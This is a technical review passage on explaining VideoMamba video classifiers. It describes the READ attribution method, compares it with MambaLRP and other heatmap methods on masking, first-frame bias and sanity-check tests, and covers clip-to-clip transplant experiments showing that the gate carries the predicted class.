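A video heatmap has to cover time as well as space, which makes the full hidden attention matrix too large to be practical. For a 16-frame clip, the small VideoMamba's matrices would take up 56 GB per block and 1.3 TB for the whole network. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues compute only the class token's row, since VideoMamba reads its classification from that token. They then estimate how much each patch in that row contributed to a chosen class's score.

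### From a patch to a class score

Within a block, only the backward scan carries information from the patches to VideoMamba's class token. In one channel c of one block, patch p contributes

a_c(p) = α_c(p) u_c(p)

to the backward scan's output at the class token. Here α_c(p) is the hidden attention weight and u_c(p) is the scan's input at the patch, after the convolution and the activation function. Apart from the token's direct term, these contributions add up exactly to the output.

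The block then multiplies each channel by the class token's gate and combines the channels in a linear layer. READ follows both steps:

φ(p) = Σ_c a_c(p) · gate_c · (g·o_c)

The vector o_c is what one unit of channel c adds to the class token's vector, and g is the direction that vector must move to raise the class score. Suppose a patch contributes 2 to the scan in one channel and 1 in another, the gates are 0.5 and 1, and g·o_c is 1 and −3. The patch's score is 2·0.5·1 + 1·1·(−3) = −2, so it counts against the class even though both of its contributions to the scan are positive. Mamba-Attribution averages over channels, so it can lose such distinctions.

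READ becomes an approximation when it adds up the scores from all blocks. Like raw attention, it gives all the credit to the position where the class token picked up information, even if that information came from another patch. In the two-block example used earlier for rollout, patch 1 would get the credit for what patch 2 contributed through it. READ also ignores how an early block changes the class token's vector, from which later blocks compute their gates and readout coefficients.

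### Correcting for the final normalisation

The obvious choice for g is the classifier's weight vector w for the class. But VideoMamba normalises the class token's final vector r before classifying, so the score depends only on the direction of r. Leaving out constants, it is

s = w·r / |r|

Take w = (1, 0) and r = (4, 3), which give s = 0.80. A contribution of (0.4, 0.3) raises w·r by 0.4, but it makes r longer without changing s. A contribution of (0, 1) adds nothing to w·r but turns r away from w, lowering s to 0.71. If we used w as the direction, we would credit the first contribution and miss the second.

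The gradient of s is correct in both cases because it removes the part of w that points along r. In VideoMamba, the removed part is 32 to 44% as long as w. But a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and the blocks change the class token's vector by a median of 23.8% of its length, and by 97% in the first block. READ therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from the vector before each block to the vector after it. The blocks' contributions then add up exactly to the change in the normalised score from the first block to the last.

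### Moving credit back through the convolution

Before the scan, a convolution mixes each token with the three before it in scan order, so a contribution that enters the scan at one position comes partly from neighbouring patches. READ redistributes that contribution among these tokens according to the size of the convolution's weights, separately for each channel and only within the same frame.

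In the first block of the small model, 63% of the weight falls on the patch itself. Averaged over all 24 blocks, the patch itself gets 32% and the three preceding patches get 34%, 24% and 11%. Credit moves by about 1.16 patches on average.

Wolf and colleagues improved heatmaps by extending the matrix to include the convolution, but left open whether it helped only by smoothing them. Trędowicz and colleagues tested this for READ by widening the redistribution with a Gaussian. This made the masking scores worse, so the gain does not come from smoothing alone. On one dataset, though, shuffling the weights between channels worked as well as assigning them correctly.

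The redistribution is still rough because it uses the convolution's weights but not the values they multiply, so even a neighbour whose input was zero gets a share. Keeping the signs of the weights produced maps that did worse than a random ranking.

### Removing contributions that cancel

A patch can score near zero because no block used it, or because large positive and negative contributions cancelled. To distinguish these cases, READ sums the patch's contributions across all blocks and channels, divides the absolute value of that sum by the sum of the contributions' absolute values, and multiplies the patch's score by the square of this ratio. Contributions of +3 and −2 give a ratio of 1/5, so the score falls from 1 to 0.04, while a patch with a single contribution of +1 keeps its score of 1.

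In each block, READ also keeps only the 96 channels that matter most for the class, out of 768 in the small model. After these two steps, the map's values no longer add up to the class score.

Both steps make the maps sparse. Half of the total relevance falls on 1.9 to 2.8% of the positions, compared with 6.6 to 8.6% for MambaLRP. The sparsity is partly built into the method and doesn't show that the remaining positions are unimportant. Covering a patch with strong evidence both for and against a class may well affect the prediction.

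### A similar method for language models

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) presents a related decomposition for Mamba language models. It keeps a separate contribution for every pair of tokens in a block, so it is closer to a block map than to a heatmap for a class. The activation function after the convolution makes this difficult because it does not split into a sum. If two tokens contribute 2 and −1, SiLU of their sum is 0.73, but applying SiLU to each and adding the results gives 1.49. Pitorro and Treviso either accept this error or remove the activation function and retrain the model. Removing it makes the split exact and leaves translation quality almost unchanged. They tested the method on small models trained to copy a string, where the correct source of each token is known. For Mamba-2, the AUC for separating correct pairs from the rest was 0.98 with LaTIM and 0.79 with hidden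 attention. The gap was smaller for the original Mamba, at 0.88 and 0.84.

### Masking frames and patches

Trędowicz and colleagues evaluated READ on the three sizes of VideoMamba that Li and colleagues released, with 7, 26 and 74 million parameters. They used three datasets:

- Something-Something v2: 174 classes of hand actions such as "throwing something", with 16 frames per clip
- Kinetics-400: 400 human activities, with 16 frames per clip
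- COIN: 180 practical tasks such as "making a salmon", with 32 frames per clip

COIN consists of links to YouTube videos, most of which no longer work, so only 706 test videos remained.

The masking test replaces parts of a clip with the clip's mean colour and records the probability of the target class. One curve plots this probability as parts are restored to a blank clip, starting with the most relevant, and the other plots it as parts are removed from the full clip in the same order. The score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. The test ranks whole frames, patches within each frame, or all patches in the clip together. These are the scores for the small model.

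| Heatmap | Frames, Something-Something | Frames, Kinetics | Frames, COIN | Patches, Something-Something | Patches, Kinetics | Patches, COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Fixed centre map | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
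| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |

Layer-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position by its own gradient. READ's main competitor is MambaLRP, which passes the class score back through the network while holding the scan's coefficients fixed.

A random ranking should score zero on average, as *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) notes for the area between two such curves. The slightly negative scores here probably come from the choice of steps. The restoring curve runs from 1/16 to 14/16 of the clip visible, and the removing curve from 15/16 to 2/16, so the removing curve is measured with slightly more of the clip visible.

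READ ranks frames better than MambaLRP on COIN and very slightly better on Kinetics-400. MambaLRP ranks frames better on Something-Something v2 and patches better on all three datasets. It also leads on all datasets and model sizes when the test ranks every patch in the clip together. With the tiny model, however, MambaLRP ranks frames better on all three datasets.

Part of this gap may come from READ's settings. Weakening the penalty for cancelling contributions, by using the ratio instead of its square, improved all scores on Something-Something v2 and Kinetics-400. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the stronger penalty because it ranked patches better in another test, which removes tokens from the sequence instead of colouring patches. Removing tokens avoids the choice of a fill colour, but it also shortens the scan and brings the remaining patches closer to the class token, which changes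 their weights.

Correcting for normalisation made a modest difference. On Kinetics-400, READ's score for patches was 0.396 with the classifier's weight vector, 0.420 with the gradient at the final vector and 0.433 with the averaged gradient.

In a more practical test, Trędowicz and colleagues masked all but the highest-ranked frames and measured how often VideoMamba still chose the correct class. It was more accurate with frames selected by READ or MambaLRP than with evenly spaced frames. On COIN, it could be more accurate with a moderate number of selected frames than with the full clip, so some of the masked frames had evidently been misleading the model.

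### Relevance at the first frame

The backward scan starts with the last frame and reaches the first frame just before the class token. In a 16-frame clip, a patch in the middle of the first frame is about 98 steps from the token, and one in the middle of the last frame is about 3,038 steps away. Even with a decay factor of 0.999 per step, their weights are 0.91 and 0.05, so the first frame has an advantage regardless of its content.

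In *Snakes and Ladders*, Lu, Salah and Poppe (2024) call this loss of earlier information in VideoMamba "historical decay" and note that scanning in both directions reduces it. This helps most positions but not the class token, which receives the video through only one of the two scans.

To see how the decay affects heatmaps, Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often the first frame had the highest relevance in 300 clips per dataset. The percentages below are for the small model.

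| Dataset | Chance | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 6.2 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 35.7 | 6.7 |
| Kinetics-400 | 6.2 | 86.7 | 14.7 | 67.0 | 28.0 |
| COIN | 3.1 | 71.7 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 3.7 |

READ stays close to chance on Something-Something v2 and COIN but not on Kinetics-400, where Integrated Gradients has less of a first-frame preference.

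READ explicitly corrects its frame scores for position. For each frame, it calculates how much could reach the class token if the content and all signs were ignored, then divides the frame's average relevance by the square root of that amount. If position alone favours one frame over another by a factor of 16, the correction reduces this to 4. Trędowicz and colleagues describe the correction only for READ, so the comparison does not show how much of MambaLRP's preference the same step would remove.

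They also gave the models 40 clips of Gaussian noise, in which no frame has meaningful content. With the model trained on Something-Something v2, the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the clip was −0.72 for MambaLRP, meaning that earlier frames scored higher. For READ it was +0.07, about the same as for a random map. With the Kinetics-400 model, the correlations were −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ.

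Trędowicz and colleagues attribute READ's lower bias to its signed scores. Position scales up positive and negative contributions by the same factor, so it should not favour either on average. MambaLRP's scores are also signed, so this can't be the whole explanation. The averaged gradient evidently helps, because replacing it with the final gradient moved READ's correlations to −0.30 and −0.40, about halfway to MambaLRP's. The correction for position may account for some of the remaining difference, but Trędowicz and colleagues do not report the noise test without it.

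Using signed scores also does not prevent peaks at the first frame. Suppose the first frame scores +4 or −4 with equal probability and each of the other 15 scores +1 or −1. The scores have no average correlation with position, but the first frame has the highest score in half of all clips.

### A bias in the map or in the model

A map that favours the first frame is wrong only if the model's output does not depend most on that frame. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that a token's influence within a state-space layer falls at least exponentially with distance. They also trained Mamba to classify small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels, with a class token at the end. Adding noise to the first 32 pixels lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 65.8%. Adding it to the last 32, next to the class token, lowered accuracy to 12.6%,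 so a faithful map of that model should favour the last pixels.

VideoMamba may behave differently, because it scans in both directions and information can travel between patches before reaching the class token. Still, the masking results suggest that MambaLRP's tendency to rank the first frame highest is not simply a mistake. On Something-Something v2 it does so five times as often as READ, yet its frame rankings predict the effect of masking better. Covering each frame in turn and comparing the average effect of the first frame with that of the others would directly test whether the model relies more on the first frame.

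Changing the scan order would test whether it causes the bias. Li and colleagues also trained VideoMamba with a temporal-first scan, which reads one position through all frames before moving to the next. In that model, the patches nearest the class token come from one corner of the image at different times. If scan order is the cause, the peaks at the first frame should weaken and relevance should shift towards that corner.

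The first-frame preference also affects a test of whether the maps highlight the right moment in a video. COIN marks when each step of a task takes place, and Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether the highest-ranked frame fell within a marked step. For the small model, the highest-ranked frame fell within a marked step in 53% of clips with READ, 47% with MambaLRP and 18% with Layer-CAM, compared with 44% for a random ranking.

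Layer-CAM's low score probably has more to do with how often it picks the first frame than with whether it recognises the step. The first frame seems to fall within a step in only 7% of clips. That is the score of the fixed centre map, which rates every frame equally and so presumably picks the first by default. Other frames fall within a step about half the time. A method that picked the first frame as often as Layer-CAM and otherwise guessed would score about 19%. The same calculation gives 48% for READ, so its 53% on the small model is weak evidence that it recognises the step. Its scores on the tiny and medium models, 59% and 58%, are better evidence, because guessing would give about 50%.

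### Random weights, other classes and a fixed centre

Some heatmaps look convincing but depend very little on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. Trędowicz and colleagues ran this test and also made maps for the class with the second-highest score. The table shows both results for the small model on Something-Something v2. It also shows a pointing score, the share of frames where the map's brightest point lies inside a box that marks a hand or object.

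| Heatmap | Pointing (higher is better) | Correlation after randomising weights | Correlation with map for runner-up class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre map | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

A map that always highlights the middle of the frame finds a hand or object 70% of the time, as often as Integrated Gradients and more often than Layer-CAM. READ finds one 81% of the time, only 11 percentage points more than the centre map. The two are nearly equal on the overlap between the brightest quarter of the map and the boxes, where READ scores 0.33 and the centre map 0.32. READ places more of its positive relevance inside the boxes than MambaLRP (86% compared with 81%), but there is no centre-map result for this measure.

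All four methods pass the test with random weights, so their maps do not depend only on the video or the scan order. However, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can easily score well on such tests and advises against using these scores to rank methods. Here, for example, Integrated Gradients has the lowest correlation but much weaker masking scores than MambaLRP or READ.

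The runner-up test is also hard to interpret on its own, because two similar actions may depend on the same hands and objects, and a faithful method could then produce similar maps for both. When Trędowicz and colleagues used a randomly chosen class instead, MambaLRP's correlation fell from 0.70 to −0.09 and READ's from 0.45 to −0.03, while Layer-CAM's stayed at 0.70. The maps from both Mamba-specific methods therefore depend on the class, and READ separates similar classes more clearly than MambaLRP does.

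### Cost and use on VMamba

READ needs no backward pass through the network, but this saves less time than one might expect. Trędowicz and colleagues rewrote MambaLRP to use a fast implementation of the scan, which made it about a hundred times faster without materially changing its maps. The totals below are for the medium model and include the classification itself. (Some timings that the paper's main text gives for this model belong to the small one.)

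| Computation | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 37 ms | 0.51 GB |
| READ | 162 ms | 3.97 GB |
| READ, block by block | 209 ms | 0.57 GB |
| MambaLRP, fast version | 180 ms | 7.52 GB |
| MambaLRP, original code | 19,844 ms | 6.59 GB |
| Layer-CAM | 231 ms | 6.17 GB |
| Integrated Gradients | 2,054 ms | 5.98 GB |

READ's clear advantage is that it works block by block and so needs hardly more memory than the classification itself. It could therefore explain predictions on hardware that cannot run MambaLRP.

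Trędowicz and colleagues tested only VideoMamba, and VMamba lacks the structure that READ relies on. VideoMamba's class token stays at the same position through every block, and residual connections add each block's contribution to it. In VMamba, one could start from all 49 final positions, but only the two blocks of the last stage add directly to the vectors there. The contributions of the other twelve blocks in VMamba-T pass through at least one downsampling layer. A version of READ for VMamba would have to trace relevance back through these layers too.

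## Which part of a block carries the predicted class

READ multiplies each patch's contribution by the class token's gate, but it treats the gate as a fixed number and assigns no credit to the patches that determined it. To test this choice, Trędowicz and colleagues moved parts of VideoMamba's computation from one clip to another. One of these transplants replaces all of a clip's hidden attention weights with those of another clip, so the results also matter for interpreting block maps.

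### Transplants between clips

The experiment first runs a donor clip through VideoMamba and stores four quantities from its blocks: the step size Δ, the coefficients B and C, and the gate. It then runs a second clip, the recipient, with one or more of these quantities replaced by the donor's. The model computes everything else as usual, starting from the recipient's patches. (Some papers also call Δ a gate, because Gu and Dao show that it generalises the gates of older recurrent networks. Here the word means only the branch that multiplies the scan's output.)

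Trędowicz and colleagues used 40 pairs of clips each from Something-Something v2 and Kinetics-400. They correlated the class scores of each mixed run with the donor's and the recipient's scores, and counted how often the predicted class was the donor's.

Two controls checked the procedure. Freezing all four quantities from the same clip reproduced that clip's scores to within about two millionths. Freezing nothing gave a correlation of 1.00 with the recipient. These controls make a coding error unlikely, but they do not show how the model reacts to a mixture of two clips.

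| Taken from the donor | Something-Something: correlation with donor | Correlation with recipient | Donor's class | Kinetics: correlation with donor | Correlation with recipient | Donor's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ, B, C and gate | 0.99 | 0.11 | 92% | 0.98 | 0.06 | 92% |
| Gate | 0.98 | 0.12 | 88% | 0.95 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Δ and gate | 0.99 | 0.12 | 92% | 0.97 | 0.06 | 98% |
| Δ, B and C | 0.16 | 0.26 | 2% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0% |
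| Δ | 0.14 | 0.35 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0% |
| B and C | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2% |

The gate alone transfers the donor's class in 35 of 40 pairs on Something-Something v2 and 37 of 40 on Kinetics-400. The correlation with the recipient's own prediction falls almost to the level of two unrelated clips (0.10 and 0.05, bottom row).

Freezing Δ, B and C, by contrast, rarely makes the model predict the donor's class. A is the same for every clip, so these three quantities fully determine the hidden attention matrix, and every block map of the mixed run is identical to the donor's. Yet the model predicts the donor's class in only one of the 80 pairs, which is no better than without any transplant, when two pairs already shared a predicted class.

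The scan's coefficients still matter to the computation. Replacing them lowers the correlation with the recipient's scores from 1.00 to 0.26 and 0.32. Most of this drop comes from Δ, since replacing only B and C leaves the correlation at 0.76 and 0.77. In MambaVision, by contrast, the dependence on the image came mostly from B and C, but Kousar and Zia used averaged coefficients and measured accuracy, so the two experiments are hard to compare.

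Some of the drop may come from the disruption itself. Kousar and Zia tested for this in MambaVision by comparing two changes to one block's output. One replaced the output with its average, and the other added a change of the same size with its channels shuffled. In the tiny model, both lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, so most of the loss did not depend on what the block had computed. Trędowicz and colleagues ran no such comparison. Their result shows that VideoMamba needs coefficients that fit the clip, but it doesn't show which information in them the model needs.

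### Sources, content and gating

The strongest argument against reading block maps as explanations follows from the fourth row of the table. Hidden attention weights show where information comes from, but the class may depend instead on what the scan carries from there and which channels the gate lets through. If so, two clips can have identical block maps and different predictions, as happened here.

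The gate can decide the class. For example, suppose there are two channels, where the first supports "opening something" and the second supports "closing something".

| | Scan output | Gate | After the gate | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | (3, 2) | (1, 0.1) | (3, 0.2) | opening |
| Recipient | (2, 3) | (0.1, 1) | (0.2, 3) | closing |
| Recipient with the donor's gate | (2, 3) | (1, 0.1) | (2, 0.3) | opening |

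The last two rows have the same scan output and hidden attention weights, so a map of those weights would be the same for both, even though the predicted class differs.

The experiment supports the role of gating more clearly than the role of the content. In the first row of the results, the scan's inputs were not transplanted, but the model still predicted the donor's class in 92% of pairs. However, only the first block's inputs come purely from the recipient, because the donor's gates alter the vectors from which each later block computes its inputs.

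The same drift makes the gate-only transplant harder to interpret. From the second block on, the model computes Δ, B and C from vectors that the donor's gates have changed, so these coefficients may also come to resemble the donor's. The table shows that adding the donor's actual coefficients makes little difference. This could be because the coefficients are unimportant or because they were already similar. A run with the donor's gate and the recipient's original Δ, B and C would distinguish these explanations.

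*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) found a comparable division of labour between attention and feed-forward networks in a video transformer. The study used only two bowling clips, one with a strike and one with a gutter ball. The model classified both as bowling but represented their outcomes differently. Copying attention outputs from the strike clip recovered part of this difference, but the feed-forward networks were its main source. An attention output combines content with attention weights, so the copying did not transfer the weights alone.

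### Why the weights might not transfer a class

The coefficients determine how information moves between positions, so they should not be expected to carry the content itself. Suppose the donor's coefficients give a high weight to a position where the donor clip shows a hand opening a bottle. If the recipient clip shows an empty table at that position, the scan collects information about the table, and no set of weights can retrieve a bottle that is not in the recipient clip.

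Coefficients can determine the answer when the input already contains the competing candidates. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) shows this with a task in which a Mamba language model has to retrieve target information from a text that also contains distractors. Accuracy improved when a flag in the prompt marked the target as relevant. Copying the values that determine Δ for the target tokens from flagged to unflagged prompts recovered the full improvement, and the reverse swap removed it. Scaling these values could bring accuracy close to perfect or close to zero.

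Kousar and Zia obtained a similar result with a language model that had to copy a random sequence. The intact model predicted 19% of the repeated tokens correctly. Replacing either B or C with averages reduced this to zero. Both tasks require selecting the right earlier token, and the scan's coefficients control that selection. A video classifier may also rely on these coefficients to select evidence, even if they cannot add evidence that is missing.

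The gate, by contrast, contains a good deal of the donor's content. In the small VideoMamba, the block computes 768 gate values from each position's vector of 384 numbers. A linear map to a larger set of numbers normally loses no information, so one could in principle recover the donor's normalised vector from its gate. The transplant supplies the donor's gate at every block, and by the last block the class token's gate reflects nearly all of the processing that led to the donor's prediction. The experiment may therefore have copied much of the donor's answer along with the gate.

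This does not fully explain the difference, because Δ, B and C also depend on the donor's content at every block and do not transfer its class. The gate's position in the block probably matters too. The gate multiplies the scan's output just before the linear layer that writes the result into the class token, so it affects the prediction more directly. Transplanting only the patches' gates, or only the early blocks' gates, would show how much of the effect depends on the class token already holding a nearly finished answer.

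### States that no real clip produces

A mixed run combines a gate from one clip with scan outputs from another, and the model was not trained on such combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show how a combination can be abnormal even when both parts are normal. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

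Such states are harmless if the unusual part does not affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues also construct cases in which an unusual state activates a pathway that normal inputs never activate, and an intervention can then produce the expected answer through that pathway. In VideoMamba, a gate taken from another input might dominate the prediction because the scan's outputs no longer match it.

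It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia language models relied on individual units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did, but only for an intervention optimised to succeed without the main causal signal. The VideoMamba transplants were not optimised in this way, so they are less suspect.

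However, the test Liu and Chen used is less reliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Applying a real gate to a real scan output can create this situation.

### Consequences for READ and the scope of the result

Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that READ keeps the part of the block that carries the class, because it includes the gate as a factor. READ does keep the gate's value, but it does not trace that value back to the patches that shaped it in earlier blocks. If the gate determines the class, those patches should receive some of the relevance. MambaLRP passes half of the relevance to the gate and from there back to those patches, which may be one reason it ranks patches better in the masking tests.

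The result is also stronger evidence against some maps than others. A map of scan weights leaves out the gate, while the extended matrix of Wolf and colleagues includes it. But even the extended matrix uses the gate as a fixed factor, like READ.

With 40 pairs per dataset, the difference between the gate and the scan's coefficients is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are uncertain. For example, 35 successes in 40 pairs are compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 95%. Trędowicz and colleagues tested one architecture and describe the experiment as a check on READ, not a claim about Mamba in general. They measured predicted classes, not heatmaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mixed run's heatmap would highlight the same patches as the donor's or the recipient's. They did not test Vim, but a similar result is plausible there because it has a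 similar gated block and class token.

### An equivalent experiment for VMamba

The final VMamba has no gate, so the gate transplant that changed the predicted class in VideoMamba can't be repeated there. If the scan's selectivity serves the same function as the gate, as Liu and colleagues argue, Δ, B and C may carry more information about the predicted class in VMamba than in VideoMamba.

In the redesign, Liu and colleagues also added feed-forward networks one step before they dropped the gate, and later shrank the state. The feed-forward networks may have taken over the gate's role, because their activation function in effect multiplies each value by a factor that depends on that value. The VideoMamba result cannot show which part, if any, took over that role.

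An equivalent experiment would use pairs of photographs and transplant these quantities in all blocks:

| Taken from the donor image | What the transplant tests |
|---|---|
| Δ, B and C on all four scan routes | whether the weights carry the class |
| The scan's inputs | whether the transported content carries it |
| The factors in the feed-forward activation function | whether scaling at each position carries it |

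In each run, the other two rows' quantities should stay at the recipient's original values so that they don't drift towards the donor's. The controls from VideoMamba would still apply, along with shuffled changes of the same size. It would also help to count how often the model still predicts the recipient's class, which Trędowicz and colleagues do not report. Using pairs with the main object in the same place would reduce the mismatch between the donor's weights and the recipient's content.

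Transplanting one block at a time could miss an effect that the blocks share. In MambaVision, removing all Mamba layers together lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 4.8 times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately.

VMamba predicts the class from the average of its last-stage vectors. Yu and Park could often identify the class from a single last-stage vector, so applying their method after a transplant could also show at which positions the donor's class appears.

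The most informative comparison would be between two VMamba networks that Liu and colleagues trained, which differ only in whether they have the gate. If Δ, B and C transferred the class much more often in the network without the gate, this would suggest that the scan's coefficients had taken over part of the gate's role. If they transferred it in neither network, the activation factors and the scan's inputs would be the next candidates for carrying the class.
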